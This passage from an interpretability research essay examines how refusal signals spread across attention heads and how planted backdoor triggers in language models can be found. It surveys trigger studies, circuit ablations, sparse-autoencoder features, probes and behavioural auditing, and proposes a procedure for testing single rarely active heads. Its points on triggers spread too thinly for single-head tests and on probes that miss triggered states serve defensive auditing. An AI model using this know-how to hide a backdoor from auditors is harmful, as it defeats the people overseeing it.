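apart from some learned scaling factors. Suppose $r_j$ is 1 for ordinary tokens and 50 for a sink with a massive activation. A head with 95% of its attention on the sink has a factor of 0.07, and an active head with only 5% there has a factor of 0.95. The same steering vector changes the active head's output about 14 times as much.

These results are good evidence about how a refusal signal spreads once it exists, but they can't show which heads normally detect a harmful request, because steering supplies the signal that those heads would otherwise produce. In Qwen 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues steered at layer 20 and analysed only the connections from that layer on, so their circuit could not include Frank's gate, which is in layer 17 of the same model.

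Some heads instead reduce refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, reports that scaling down 3% of the heads it identified as suppressing refusal brought the rate of harmful output below 10%. The paper notes that self-repair limits what such ablations can achieve.

### Models with planted triggers

With a planted trigger, researchers know exactly which inputs should activate the mechanism. For example, the Gaperon developers put harmless triggers in their models' training data. Each trigger is three Latin words that make the model continue an English text in French or German.

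Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the heads that respond to these triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Using 1,000 English passages, they averaged each head's output over runs with a real trigger, then patched that average into runs with a fake trigger of the same length. They also identified the heads that matter when the passage itself is in French or German. Three to six of the top ten heads in each group were the same. The trigger is extremely rare, but many of its heads also work on ordinary text, so a search restricted to rarely active heads would miss them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse existing heads.

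The effect can also be too spread out for tests on single heads. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored one head at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 6, no head restored more than about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. When the trigger's nine tokens were in random order, all 128 heads had effects close to zero, so they would have looked useless in a test without the correct trigger.

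The model switched to French in 98.9% of cases when the trigger's three words were in their original order, and in at least 96% of cases for four of the five other orders. Searching for inputs similar to a suspected trigger can therefore succeed even if the guess is not exact.

Other planted behaviours seem easier to separate from the rest of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained on-off switches for a model's components, using prompts with and without a known trigger. The backdoor circuit they found comprised 0.42% of the components. Switching it off reduced the triggered behaviour from 100% to 0.4%, and the model kept more than 99% of its general performance. This backdoor may be more isolated than the Gaperon triggers because Yu and colleagues added it by fine-tuning, whereas the Gaperon triggers were part of the original training. Their search also favoured a separable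 circuit, because it penalised overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the model. The search requires a known trigger, which auditors usually don't have.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also reports that single heads matter for a planted trigger, with the largest effects in layers 5 and 11. However, it tested this by making the heads attend evenly to all tokens, which can disturb the model by activating idle heads. Some triggers may not produce a recognisable attention pattern. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that a defence based on unusual heads works less well when the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, because there is no single word for the heads to attend to.

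A component that is active only on triggered prompts may still not cause the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models and scored each feature by how well its activity separates triggered prompts from other text. On this score, called F1, 1 is perfect. They then tried to cause the language switch by adding a feature and to prevent it by removing features. The table gives the best results from their main type of autoencoder, called JumpReLU, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures in one row may come from different training runs:

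| Trigger and SAE training data | Detection (F1) | Switches after adding a feature | Fewer switches after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, ordinary training mix | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French, more triggered examples | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, ordinary training mix | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

With the ordinary mix, the features detected both triggers equally well but controlled only the French one. Antoun and colleagues therefore call a feature a detector if it separates the prompts, and a causal handle only if intervening on it changes the behaviour. The table also shows that removing features worked twice as well with the enriched mix, where triggered examples made up 1% of the data, as with the ordinary mix, where they made up about 0.02%. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't enrich the training data this way.

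### Testing one rarely active head

Frank's gate head in Qwen3-8B is a good candidate for a complete test because the search for inputs that activate it is already partly done.

To detect when the head leaves its resting state, a researcher should record at every position how much of the head's attention goes to the sink and how far its output $h(x)$ is from its default $c$. The default can be the average output at positions where the sink receives at least 95% of the attention. The distance $\|h(x)-c\|$ is necessary because the gate attends to punctuation on control prompts, and a researcher can't tell from the attention pattern alone whether it is idle there. The largest distance in each prompt is more useful than the average, since a head may act at only one position in thousands.

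**Researchers can search for inputs that activate the head.** Sorting a large and varied collection of text by this distance reveals the head's common uses. Pairs of prompts that differ in one word, like those used by Frank and by Chu and colleagues, are better for testing a suspected use. If the head responds to a known feature, researchers can look for other features that the head's key matrix maps to nearly the same direction. Luger and colleagues did this with the feature for a correct multiple-choice answer and found features for other kinds of relevant content. Varying one detail of an input at a time can show where the activity stops, as it did for the year 1986.

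If nobody knows what to look for, comparing the suspect model with another can suggest inputs to test. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took a model they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts related to the hidden behaviour.

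Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top the relevant groups came. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, and a random order scored 0.18. For one that responds to a fixed string of characters, the ranking scored only 0.40, and a random order scored 0.17. The method is promising, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers when they created the prompts, and a random collection might not contain any.

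Researchers should measure a rarely active head's effect only on prompts where it is active. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 nat between prompts, 20 active prompts are enough to estimate an average effect of 2 nats with a standard error of about 0.2. If the head is active on one prompt in 1,000, finding those 20 by random sampling would take about 20,000 prompts. Researchers should use some active prompts to find the head and others to test it, so that chance in the selection doesn't inflate the estimate. They should also report the effect separately from how often the head is active.

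Frank first used 24 pairs of sensitive and control prompts, and then 120. Replacing the gate's output on a sensitive prompt with its output on the control reduced the difference between the two prompts by 1.13%, and the reverse replacement produced 0.34% of it. Both effects are small, but none of 10,000 random reassignments of the data gave a combined result as large. Frank ran this test on only ten heads, selected by an earlier screening, so another head could have a stronger effect.

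**Compare two replacements, with other heads' attention frozen and free.** One replacement should be the head's default output, and the other its output on the matched control. If the default does more damage, the head probably also writes something useful on control prompts, which patching between the two prompts can't detect. The researcher then repeats both tests with all other attention weights frozen. The possible results suggest different explanations:

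| Effect with attention frozen | Effect with attention free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Other heads shift their attention and compensate |
| Small | Large | The head changes where later heads attend |
| Large | Large | The head acts directly, or changes what later heads copy |
| Small | Small | No sign of an effect on these prompts |

Frank has shown that later heads contribute less when the gate is removed and their attention is free to change. Repeating the experiment with their attention frozen would show whether the gate mainly directs their attention or changes what they copy. The steering results suggest that it changes what they copy, but steering bypasses the gate, so these results aren't conclusive. If all the effects are small, the researcher should also remove the head together with other candidates, since no single head mattered much for the French trigger.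 Removing a random group of the same size from the same layers would show how much damage any such removal does.

If the head stays inactive on 3,000 independent prompts, the report can describe it as "not seen active on this data; rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence", but not as "unused", because no sample can show that it is inactive on every possible input. The report should also name the source of the prompts and any obvious gaps, such as other languages, computer code or encoded text.

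### Whether other tests are a better use of effort

Applying this procedure to a whole model takes a lot of compute. Testing two replacements on 20 prompts, each with frozen and free attention, requires 80 altered runs per head. That makes about 92,000 runs for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B and 1.3 million for the 16,128 heads of Llama 3.1 405B, before any tests on groups. Screening heads for activity takes much less compute, because a single run can record all of them. The search for activating inputs is the hardest part to plan, because a researcher who has found nothing can't tell whether to continue.

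Behavioural tests may find a problem faster, because they don't require knowing which component causes it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and measures how often an AI agent can identify the behaviour with different tools. Agents succeeded most often with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Part of the gap may exist because the agents did not always make good use of accurate hints from other tools. Even so, an auditor with a limited budget has good reason to begin with behavioural tests.

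Probing is another alternative that takes little compute. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which linear probes detected that a model was about to switch to its planted behaviour. The AUROC was above 99%, so a case with the planted behaviour nearly always scored higher than one without it. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of examples that did not include the trigger. Such a probe can raise an alarm the first time the trigger appears, even if nobody has identified the heads involved.

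However, a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English text. Through most of the middle and later layers, these probes classified the triggered state as English, even though the signal that later produced French was present. A probe trained on the wrong contrast can therefore give false reassurance, as can an ablation on the wrong prompts.

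The same criticism applies to work on single heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists false confidence from partial understanding and the diversion of resources from other methods among the field's risks. But behavioural tests have the sampling problem too. If a model gives 3,000 harmless answers in a row, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is also 0.1%, and only for prompts from the same source. Internal measurements can sometimes do better, because activity may rise on prompts that are close to a trigger but don't produce the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues found this for several backdoors.

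Behavioural tests and probes are therefore the better starting point for finding out whether a model has a hidden behaviour. Testing a single head is worthwhile when a decision depends on that head, for example when a developer wants to delete it to save computation, or when a safety argument relies on it being inactive.
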